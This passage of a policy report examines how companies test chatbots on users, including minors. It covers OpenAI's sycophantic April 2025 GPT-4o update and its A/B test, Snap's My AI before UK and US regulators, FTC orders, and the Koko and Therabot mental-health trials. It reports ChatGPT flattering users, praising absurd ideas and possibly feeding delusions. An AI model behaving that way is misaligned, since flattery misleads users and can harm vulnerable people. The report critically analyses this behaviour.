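OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test as evidence that the training had worked. The test therefore had the same flaw as the training, and adding users would not have helped much. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as how often the model endorsed plainly false statements.

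### Why the user signals won

OpenAI launched the update after good evaluations and a good A/B test, although some testers had misgivings that they could not quantify. A week later, it called this "the wrong call". It attributed the mistake to having a less formal process for reviewing a model's general behaviour than for reviewing recognised safety risks. The testers could have won the argument with a measurement of sycophancy, but the launch process did not include one.

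That gap was avoidable, since the rival company Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported this in a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It also reported that OpenAI A/B tested several versions of the update, and that the best performer was one staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then said that HH felt off, and three employees said that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

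This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged the problem in hands-on testing, unless the team discussed it without making a formal objection. OpenAI also lists the vibe check before the A/B test, while the Times reporters put it afterwards. If the reporters are right, managers already knew which version had won the A/B test when they heard the team's doubts.

### Engagement as a measure of success

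OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" only in passing in its own accounts. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that tracking such figures was controversial when OpenAI started doing so in early 2023, because its researchers had previously cared about whether a demonstration was impressive.

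OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the use of return rates by saying that people return to a product when it is useful. This is often true, and a company that ignored return rates might miss that an update had made its chatbot worse at everyday tasks. But return rates do not distinguish a student who comes back for help with chemistry from one who comes back because nobody else agrees with them. In the month-long trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, the participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, a company could not safely take a rise in use as a sign that its users were doing well.

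OpenAI still sought to increase usage after the episode. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

Several lawsuits make a stronger accusation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to draw users into longer conversations, which would bring in more training data and more paid subscriptions. A private suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement". Eight more states sued in October 2026, but their suits add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the states coordinated them, share the same counsel and use large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in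 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The public evidence supports a narrower claim than the lawsuits make. It shows that OpenAI released a version that did well on daily return by users despite doubts among some of its staff, but not that the company set out to make ChatGPT flatter users. Florida bases its factual allegations on press reports, outside studies and OpenAI's public statements, and cites no internal A/B test records. Its allegations also concern GPT-4o in general more than the April update. The complaint describes at length the suicide of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, who died before OpenAI released that update.

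More details may become public, because New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for information on sycophancy, its policies towards minors and how it maintains engagement. Ynetnews reported the subpoena in *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

### The withdrawal and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one user who asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an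 earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was able to fully withdraw the update just five days after first releasing it, partly because the fault was easy to see and the users who disliked it were vocal. People whom a chatbot is leading into a delusion may not complain, because they may be delighted with it. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so it could not tell how common such cases were.

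OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test also cannot show that a version is safe, because it only compares a new version with the current one.

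In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its A/B tests. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. In some cases, it would also offer a new model to volunteers first. This is the only promised change that comes close to consent, because volunteers at least know that they are testing something.

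### Whether teenagers were in the test

ChatGPT was open to users aged thirteen and over, and OpenAI's terms required those under eighteen to have a parent's permission. Neither of the company's accounts mentions the ages of the people in the A/B test, and nothing public shows that OpenAI excluded minors from any test group.

OpenAI would have struggled to reliably exclude minors from its A/B tests. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check at all, and OpenAI was still planning age verification in November 2025. At best, it could have excluded accounts whose owners had said they were under eighteen. If it drew the test group at random from ordinary accounts, the group almost certainly included teenagers.

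For those teenagers, the closest thing to parental permission for the experiment was a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not describe asking the teenagers themselves to agree to the test. Its employees reviewed the model beforehand and were the only people who could stop the test. The situation was much like that in Facebook's experiment, except that a chatbot replies to each user personally, and some of those users were asking it for advice about their lives. OpenAI wrote that such personal use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

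### A harm too rare for the test to find

The sycophancy was common enough that ordinary users noticed it within two days. Rarer harms pose a different problem, which a hypothetical example can show.

Suppose a company gives 500,000 teenagers a warmer version of its chatbot and leaves another 500,000 on the old one. During the test, 1 in 100,000 of those on the old version suffers serious harm, such as self-harm that leads to a hospital admission, and the warmer version doubles that rate. The company should expect five cases on the old version and ten on the warmer one.

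The added risk to each teenager is 1 in 100,000, which a review board might well call minimal, but the test still produces five extra cases of serious harm. If the company then releases the warmer version to 20 million teenagers for the same length of time, it should expect 200 extra cases.

The test would probably not warn the company. Ten cases against five looks like a clear difference, but if both versions were equally safe and chance alone divided fifteen cases between the groups, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30 per cent of the time. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

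n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.00001 and 0.00002, n is about 2.4 million teenagers in each group. With 500,000 in each, the company has only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of harm.

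A company as large as OpenAI might be able to run the bigger test, but giving the warmer version to 2.4 million teenagers would lead to about 24 extra cases. The company would be harming children to get a statistically reliable result, although launching without the test could harm more of them. It would be better to count a more common warning sign than to wait for the worst outcome.

A later estimate from OpenAI suggests that a company could notice trouble in a test of fairly ordinary size if it tracked possible signs of psychosis or mania. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or 70 in 100,000, showed such signs. By the same formula, a test could detect a doubling of that rate with about 34,000 users in each group, and a rise of one fifth with about 620,000. The signs are only a rough guide, because software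 that looks for them will flag some people who are well and miss others who are not, and the rate among teenagers may differ.

### What product tests could borrow from clinical trials

Clinical researchers also need to spot harm before too many people suffer it. Many larger or riskier trials therefore have a data monitoring board, a small panel of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial's sponsor. During the trial, the board sees the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor and investigators normally do not. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

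The board usually works from stopping rules that the trial's designers wrote before the first patient enrolled. It needs these rules because checking the data repeatedly creates false alarms. If researchers check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, they will find a difference in about 14 per cent of trials where none exists. The board therefore normally requires much stronger evidence than this threshold to stop a trial early because a treatment seems to work. It will often accept weaker evidence to stop because of harm, since the consequences of being wrong are different.

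Much of this could carry over to chatbots. Before a test, a company could write down which harms it will count, when it will check for them and what result will end the test or block the launch. OpenAI's accounts mention no such limits for the April update. If OpenAI had set a limit on sycophancy in advance, it would have had to measure it, and the testers could have pointed to more than a feeling. A company could also show the results for each group to people whose pay and promotion do not depend on usage.

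Those people would not have to wait for statistical significance. Monitoring boards also look at individual cases. In the invented example, a single conversation in which the warmer chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm would be a good reason to pause the test, whatever the totals.

Follow-up is much harder to copy from clinical trials. Patients in a trial have agreed to return for visits, and investigators must report serious harm when they learn of it. A chatbot company mostly sees what its users type. A teenager who goes into hospital may disappear from the data, and an analyst might record only a small loss of engagement. To find out what happened, the company would need permission to contact families or obtain medical records. Even reading distressed teenagers' conversations for safety purposes intrudes on their privacy.

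A full board for every test would also be impractical for a company that runs many short tests. The company could reserve outside monitors for changes to a chatbot's personality, memory or emotional tone, and rely on automatic limits for other changes. Someone would still have to decide which changes were routine, a decision Facebook made itself.

A product test also has no clear end, because a staged release gradually becomes the launch, whereas a new drug normally reaches the market only after its trials. After the launch, a company could keep a small random group on the old version for some months, which might eventually provide enough data to detect a rare harm. This would work poorly if the old version had the same fault, as GG did.

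A monitoring board usually only advises the sponsor. Drug companies take its advice seriously partly because a company that ignored a safety warning would normally have to answer to a review board and a regulator. A chatbot company that set up a similar panel for its A/B tests could overrule it without telling anyone.

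## Snapchat's My AI and the reach of privacy and consumer law

Most of what the public knows about Facebook's and OpenAI's tests comes from the companies and their employees. Privacy law offers another way to get information. UK law required Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, to assess the risks of its chatbot in writing before launching it in 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later made Snap hand over what it had written.

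### A release that began with teenagers

Snap started considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI on February 27. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, with Snap's own instructions and filters added. By May, the notice users saw when they first opened My AI described it as "an experimental chatbot".

Snap first offered My AI to people who paid for Snapchat+, a subscription it sometimes uses to see how its most engaged users receive a new feature. It opened the chatbot to everyone in the UK on April 19.

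My AI's first users were unusually young, which made starting with a small group less cautious than it normally is. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), users aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5 per cent of Snapchat's daily UK users in May 2024. When only subscribers had My AI, this age group made up about 35.5 per cent of the chatbot's daily users. After the general release, it made up about 13 per cent of My AI's monthly users. Teenagers' share was therefore highest when Snap knew least about how the chatbot behaved. Snap could have limited the first stage to adult subscribers, at least by the ages on their accounts.

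### The risk assessment and the ICO's investigation

Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and list its safeguards. If the assessment shows that the risk will stay high despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the Information Commissioner before it starts.

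Snap dated its first assessment February 24, three days before the launch. It rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable" and "significant". After listing safeguards, none specific to children, it recorded the remaining risk to this group as "high" and marked it "accepted". Snap repeated these ratings in three more versions, the last dated May 26, and did not consult the Commissioner.

Snap asked the ICO in March for a meeting, which took place on April 20, the day after the full UK launch. When the ICO then asked informally for the assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and said it was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO had to issue a formal demand, and received unredacted copies of all four versions on June 5.

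In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice with its provisional view that Snap had broken both articles. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI from UK users until it had assessed the risks properly (ICO, 2023).

Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. In a signed statement, a senior executive said that meetings just before the launch had settled on "medium", and that nobody noticed the wrong entry as the team carried it from one version to the next. The ICO accepted this explanation, but remarked that such an important error had gone uncorrected through four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

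In November 2023 Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed assessment. It covered seven risks, including the risk that teenagers would rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. For each, Snap gave its reasoning, safeguards and the alternatives it had rejected. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law and closed the case without enforcement. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

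Snap itself had not done so, at least not adequately in writing. Teenagers had been using My AI for almost nine months before Snap produced a risk assessment that satisfied the ICO. The ICO described the earlier assessments as "cursory", but made no final finding on whether the one Snap had at launch was lawful.

### The Children's Code

The ICO also publishes the Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets 15 standards for using children's data. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in its account of the case, even if they are designed for adults. It treats everyone under 18 as a child. Under the Code, companies should put the child's best interests first, set privacy settings high by default and carry out an impact assessment. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account when they judge whether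 a company has followed data protection law, but breaking the Code is not an offence in itself.

Two of its standards bear on product tests. One is that companies should not use children's data in ways that "have been shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing". This could rule out using teenagers' chat histories to find the chatbot personality that keeps them talking longest, but probably only once there is evidence of harm. For a new kind of product, there is little evidence either way. The other standard, on impact assessments, is that companies should seek the views of children and parents where the company's size and the risks justify it. This gives families some say in a product's design, but it is not parental permission or assent, because the company can go ahead even if they object.

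### Whether an impact assessment does the work of an ethics review

| | Impact assessment in the UK | IRB review in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The company, with advice from its data protection officer | The researchers write the plan and the board judges it |
| Who sees it | Company staff, and the ICO if it asks or the company reports a high remaining risk | The board, including at least one member with no tie to the institution |
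| Which risks count | Risks to people's rights and freedoms from the use of their data | Risks to the subjects from taking part in the study |
| Approval before the start | Not required | Required |
| Who can stop the activity | The company, or the ICO through enforcement | The researchers or the board |

The impact assessment has some advantages. The duty to write one does not depend on who pays for a project or whether anyone calls it research, so it applies to the kind of product testing that the Common Rule leaves out. The assessment also covers everyone who will use the product, not only the people in a test. The risks it covers go well beyond leaks and misuse of data, because the ICO reads "rights and freedoms" as people's general human rights. That is why loneliness and harmful advice could appear in Snap's fifth assessment.

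It lacks independent judgement. The company rates its own risks, and that rating determines whether it has to consult the regulator. A company that rates its risks as "medium" can launch without consulting the regulator, so it has an incentive to choose that rating.

Even when the ICO got involved, it mostly checked whether Snap had considered the risks, not whether Snap was right about them. Snap concluded, for example, that users would if anything be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO made no finding on whether that was reasonable, and stressed that its decision did not endorse Snap's conclusions. A review board that found the claim implausible could have refused to approve the study until the researchers produced evidence.

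An assessment also needs to match the product to be useful. Early versions of Snap's assessment relied on a warning, in the notice shown at first use, not to share sensitive information. Snap moved that warning to a support page in May 2023 and did not restore it to the notice until December, despite evidence that users were telling My AI about matters such as their sexual orientation.

In Snap's defence, requiring approval for every new feature would be slow, and the ICO could hardly judge thousands of them. The investigation also improved the product. Snap rewrote the notice to make it clearer to teenagers, and by February 2024 parents who used its Family Centre could switch My AI off on their child's account. But a review board would have raised the question of parental control before any teenager used the chatbot. Teenagers' only agreement was their decision to continue after the notice,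 and users without a subscription could not remove My AI from the top of their chat list.

### The FTC's referral to the Justice Department

US federal law imposes no general duty to write an impact assessment. For teenagers, the main federal protection is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A review board similarly weighs risks and benefits, but before a study begins, and researchers must justify the study. Under Section 5, the government must show that a practice is unfair or deceptive, usually after the product has launched.

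In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint against Snap over My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) alleged "risks and harms to young users" from the chatbot. The investigation began as a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement with the FTC. The FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when a company violates a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025).

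All three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral, and the two Republicans were absent. One of the absent commissioners, Ferguson (2025), argued in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He became the agency's chairman a few days later. There is no public sign that the Justice Department has filed the complaint, so the FTC's evidence about what My AI did to young users remains secret.

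### COPPA, internal operations and AI training

American law is stricter about younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to obtain verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose personal information from a child under 13. It covers services directed to children and services whose operators actually know they are collecting data from a child under 13, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarised. It does not cover the 13- to 17-year-olds who were the focus of the ICO's case.

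COPPA is of limited use as a rule about experiments because it regulates the collection and use of information, and only indirectly what a company shows a child. It also has an exception that probably covers many A/B tests. A company needs no parental consent to collect a persistent identifier, such as a cookie or device number, if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only to support the service's "internal operations". The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) defines these to include activities necessary to "maintain or analyze the functioning" of the service or to personalise its content. The company may not use the identifier to contact a particular person or build a profile of them.

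The definition does not mention A/B tests. But in its commentary on the 2013 version of the rule, the FTC wrote that the words "maintain or analyze" already covered "optimization" and "statistical reporting", and a simple A/B test involves little more than these. Suppose a maths game for nine-year-olds uses device identifiers to show half its players a new reward screen, then counts how many finish the level. The company could probably do this without asking any parent.

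In 2024 the FTC proposed that the exception should no longer cover processes that encourage or prompt children to use a service. That could have ruled out many tests aimed at increasing engagement, but the agency left the limit out of the final rule. Instead, a company that relies on the exception must now disclose which internal operations it collects identifiers for and how it prevents other uses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*. A parent who read the notice might learn that the company analyses how its game works, but not that their child was in an experiment.

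A chatbot test is harder to fit into the exception because a child's messages, stored with the child's account, usually count as personal information. The company would therefore need a parent's consent, but it would normally have obtained that when the child signed up. It would not have to ask again before testing a warmer chatbot personality unless it materially changed what it did with the data.

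The 2025 rule is firmer about AI training. The FTC wrote in its commentary that disclosing a child's data to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service and requires consent (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2025). The parent must give this consent separately (Akin Gump, *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children*, 2025). So sending messages to an outside AI developer to generate replies is presumably integral to a children's app, but letting the developer train its next model on them is not. The passage concerns disclosure to others, so it does not directly address a company that trains its own model on its young users' conversations, though the rule's ban on keeping children's data indefinitely would still limit that. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply.

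### The FTC's orders to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025, under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025). The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

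The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires much more information than any of these companies has published. For any research, including A/B tests, on how a chatbot harms people or affects how long they use it, a company must give the goals, methods, dates and findings, the number and ages of the subjects, and the names of those who oversaw it. For each version, the company must describe what it tested before release, including any red-teaming and any differences between age groups, and which measures and thresholds it used. It must also give the job title of whoever approved the release. The FTC also asks about monitoring after launch, safeguards the company considered and rejected, and usage patterns among minors. It demanded privacy impact assessments and documents about concerns employees raised, which in OpenAI's case might show what its testers told managers before the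 April 2025 update.

A review board would want most of this information before the test. The order does not require companies to say whether the subjects or their parents agreed to take part, or whether an ethics committee reviewed the research. The omission is understandable because no federal rule requires consent or ethics review for this kind of testing, though several bills in Congress and the states would restrict product research on minors. The order only obliges companies to answer, so the FTC would need to bring a separate case to stop a test.

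The companies had 45 days to respond, but by December 2026 the FTC had apparently published no report. That is not unusual, since its study of social media and video companies took from December 2020 to September 2024. Any report will give confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so it may not reveal which companies ran which tests, or on which users.

The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to enforcement. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the 2025 study, and it is unclear whether the investigation draws on those companies' answers.

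## Koko and Therabot: chatbots tried on people in distress

Many people use general chatbots for mental health care, though OpenAI and its competitors don't market them for it. Koko and Dartmouth College have both tried AI on people who wanted help with their mental health. Koko, a nonprofit that runs a free online support service, tested it on its own users in 2022 without an ethics review. Dartmouth recruited volunteers for a clinical trial of a chatbot called Therabot and published the results in March 2025.

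### GPT-3 in Koko's peer support

Koko connects teenagers and adults with volunteers through messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord. A user describes a worry in a few sentences, and a volunteer replies anonymously with a short message. Koko generally invites people who ask for help to advise others too, so the volunteer may also be struggling. Koko says it has had more than two million users, most of them adolescents, according to a New Scientist report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

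In October 2022 Koko gave its volunteers a tool built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It drafted replies that the volunteers could edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, reported on Twitter in January 2023 that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that volunteers wrote alone, and that response times had halved to under a minute. Koko still withdrew the tool after a few days because, Morris wrote, "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

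The ratings are weak evidence that the tool helped. Volunteers chose when to use it, so they may have used it for easier posts, and people can rate a message highly without feeling better.

Morris also wrote that the tool stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users, and Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had not told them beforehand. Morris disputed this in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. He said that by "people" he meant himself and his team, that Koko explained the AI when users signed up, and that each AI-assisted message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". However, Koko's Discord server introduced the service as a way to reach "real people who truly get you". Even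 on Morris's account, users were told only about the AI. Informed consent would also have required telling them about the experiment and its risks and asking whether they wanted to take part.

No review board saw the plan. Morris at first said that the test "would be exempt" from consent requirements because he did not intend to publish the results. This was a poor reason because the Common Rule defines research by what it is designed for, and he had just told the public what Koko had learned. A simpler argument was that the rule does not bind a private organisation without federal funding. Edwards mistakenly cited the federal consent rules as if they covered all research, and had to correct the article.

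John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that people seeking this kind of support are vulnerable and that anyone testing technology on them should "overly disclose". He said peer support can work very well when the supporters have training, but Koko's users don't get any. The volunteer who read each draft was the experiment's main safeguard. An untrained volunteer would probably catch a bizarre reply but might miss one that was subtly wrong for a suicidal reader.

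Morris agreed that review of such work outside universities was "an important question" and said that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss it. Like Facebook, Koko attracted criticism because it had been open about a test. Torous complained that companies in this field often don't publish failed experiments, so nobody else learns from them.

### Koko's study of young people at risk

A few weeks before the GPT-3 test, Koko had run a more delicate experiment using a scripted chatbot and an online form, not generative AI. In August and September 2022, software picked out posts on platforms including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram that contained any of more than a thousand words and phrases suggesting a risk of self-harm. It sent some of the people who wrote them, aged 18 to 25, to Koko's chatbot, which asked what they were struggling with.

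Koko randomly divided users who seemed to be at risk into two groups. One group got the number of a crisis hotline, and the other got a one-minute exercise in which they listed what had upset them, how they might cope and whom they could call. The exercise ended with a written safety plan and details of a hotline. The study had 374 participants. Ten minutes later, those who had done the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness, and they were more than twice as likely to say that they had used the resources Koko gave them.

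The participants had agreed only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned that Koko might use their data for research. Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University and co-author of the study, submitted the project to her university's review board. The board's office decided the project was not human subjects research, because nobody at Stony Brook would recruit participants, interact with them or collect data. Schleider said Koko's staff had designed the study and her lab only analysed records without names.

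The university's board considered only the university's share of the work, and no outside board considered Koko's. Cornell had used similar reasoning about Facebook's emotion experiment, but the people in this experiment may have been suicidal.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the study "completely, horribly unethical". Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute asked whether any participants had later killed themselves, which a ten-minute follow-up could not show. Morris replied that Koko had looked at longer-term effects, and that social media platforms normally do no follow-up. He also defended the lack of a separate consent form, saying that asking for consent at that moment would have driven many people away before they got help.

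Caplan seems to judge the experiment itself too harshly. The control group received what platforms usually offer, and the other group received a hotline number and a brief plan. A review board might well have approved this and even waived consent. But it would first have asked what Koko would do if a participant reported feeling worse, and there is no sign that anyone independent of Koko asked that.

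*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a much larger trial that Koko had also worked on, with Harvard researchers. They tested a short message meant to overcome people's reluctance to use crisis services. According to the registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Brief Online Help Seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, the trial enrolled 39,450 people and excluded anyone not in crisis. Another copy, on the website Syfrah, lists children as eligible. So researchers can include people in crisis, and even minors, when the intervention is a short fixed text. A chatbot that writes its own replies is riskier because nobody can read them all in advance.

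### The Therabot trial

Dartmouth researchers began developing Therabot in 2019. Early versions, trained on online support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, as its leader Nicholas Jacobson explained at a November 2025 meeting recorded in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

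In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe how their team recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The team screened the volunteers and sorted them into three groups, for people with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They then randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list. Those on the list got the chatbot after the trial ended at eight weeks. A review board approved the trial, and the participants gave informed consent.

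Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported average reductions of 51 per cent in symptoms of depression, 31 per cent in symptoms of anxiety and 19 per cent in concerns about weight and body image. Participants said they could trust Therabot about as much as a human professional.

Among people with depression, the average depression score had fallen at eight weeks by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale for those who used Therabot and by 4.2 points for those on the waiting list. More than half of the improvement might therefore have happened without Therabot, perhaps because people tend to volunteer for such trials when they feel especially bad. The remaining difference of 3.7 points is still substantial for a four-week treatment. But people on a waiting list know they aren't getting the treatment, which may affect how they rate themselves. The trial also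 can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from that of having something responsive to talk to.

Other researchers have used more demanding comparisons. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in which 160 adults used either a generative AI version of the Woebot chatbot or a version that followed fixed rules. The trial was double-blind, so expectations should have affected both groups equally. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment. This design tests whether a specialised chatbot is any better than the general one people already have, which a comparison with a waiting list cannot do.

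During the Therabot trial, software looked for signs of a crisis and offered users ways to get help. Staff also read every message in near real time and, where necessary, assessed the risk and intervened clinically. Jacobson told the FDA committee that his team never used the conversations to train the model. Therabot's users were much better protected than Koko's, but the trial tested the chatbot together with a team of clinicians, and a company with millions of users could not afford to provide the same supervision. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said in Dartmouth's account that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

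### The people whom the trials leave out

The Therabot trial was the first of its kind, and its team reasonably chose not to enrol minors or people who were actively suicidal or had mania or psychosis. But people in all of these groups can use general chatbots, and many do. A 2026 study in JAMA Pediatrics found that up to one in five teenagers and young adults used digital tools such as chatbots for mental health, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations each week. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

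The trial cannot show how safe ChatGPT is for any of them. Therabot was a different product, with expert-written training data and staff who monitored its conversations, and the sample did not include the people most likely to be harmed. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes a warning from Heinz and his colleagues that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical-level symptoms. A company that cited the trial in support of its general chatbot would be misusing the evidence.

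Some of these users have few alternatives. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reports polling in which uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI tools for mental health advice. Nearly 60 per cent of adults who used AI for this purpose never followed up with a human professional. For people who would otherwise get no help, comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is fairly realistic.

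### Trials with adolescents

The Therabot and Woebot trials and the one by Kuta and her colleagues enrolled only adults, so they provide little evidence about depressed fifteen-year-olds. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed younger patients (aged 21 and under) at its November 2025 meeting. It wanted a much higher standard of evidence for them, including large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, continuous oversight by clinicians and designs specific to each age group, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen went further at the meeting, arguing that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy at all until trials had proved it safe and effective in adults.

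Testing on adults first is normal in medicine, and it works well when children can't get the product in the meantime. In this case, children can get something similar from any general chatbot, so a long delay would leave them with the untested version. Large trials with young people are also possible. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a randomised trial of a 20- to 30-minute online self-help session with 2,452 adolescents, although that session did not use AI.

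Getting parents' permission, which a trial normally requires, would be the hardest part. The committee thought a chatbot might particularly help adolescents who cannot see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance, but the permission requirement could exclude those adolescents.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old who has told nobody about her depression wants to join a trial of a therapy chatbot. Under section 405 of the US rules for research on children, one parent's permission would be enough, but asking for it would reveal her depression. The waiver of parental permission for minimal-risk research would be hard to justify for an experimental depression treatment. Another waiver covers children whom permission would do little to protect, such as abused children, but it would probably not apply to a teenager who is just embarrassed to tell her parents.

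Her own assent would have to cover what happens in a crisis. Before she starts, she should know who reads her messages, whether anyone reads them overnight, and when the researchers would call her parents. The researchers could not safely promise her complete secrecy, but if they reported every dark remark to her parents, she might hide her suicidal thoughts from the study and tell them to ChatGPT instead. A better rule might be for a clinician to speak to her first and involve her parents if she seems to be in real danger, and for the assent form to explain this in plain words.

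### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

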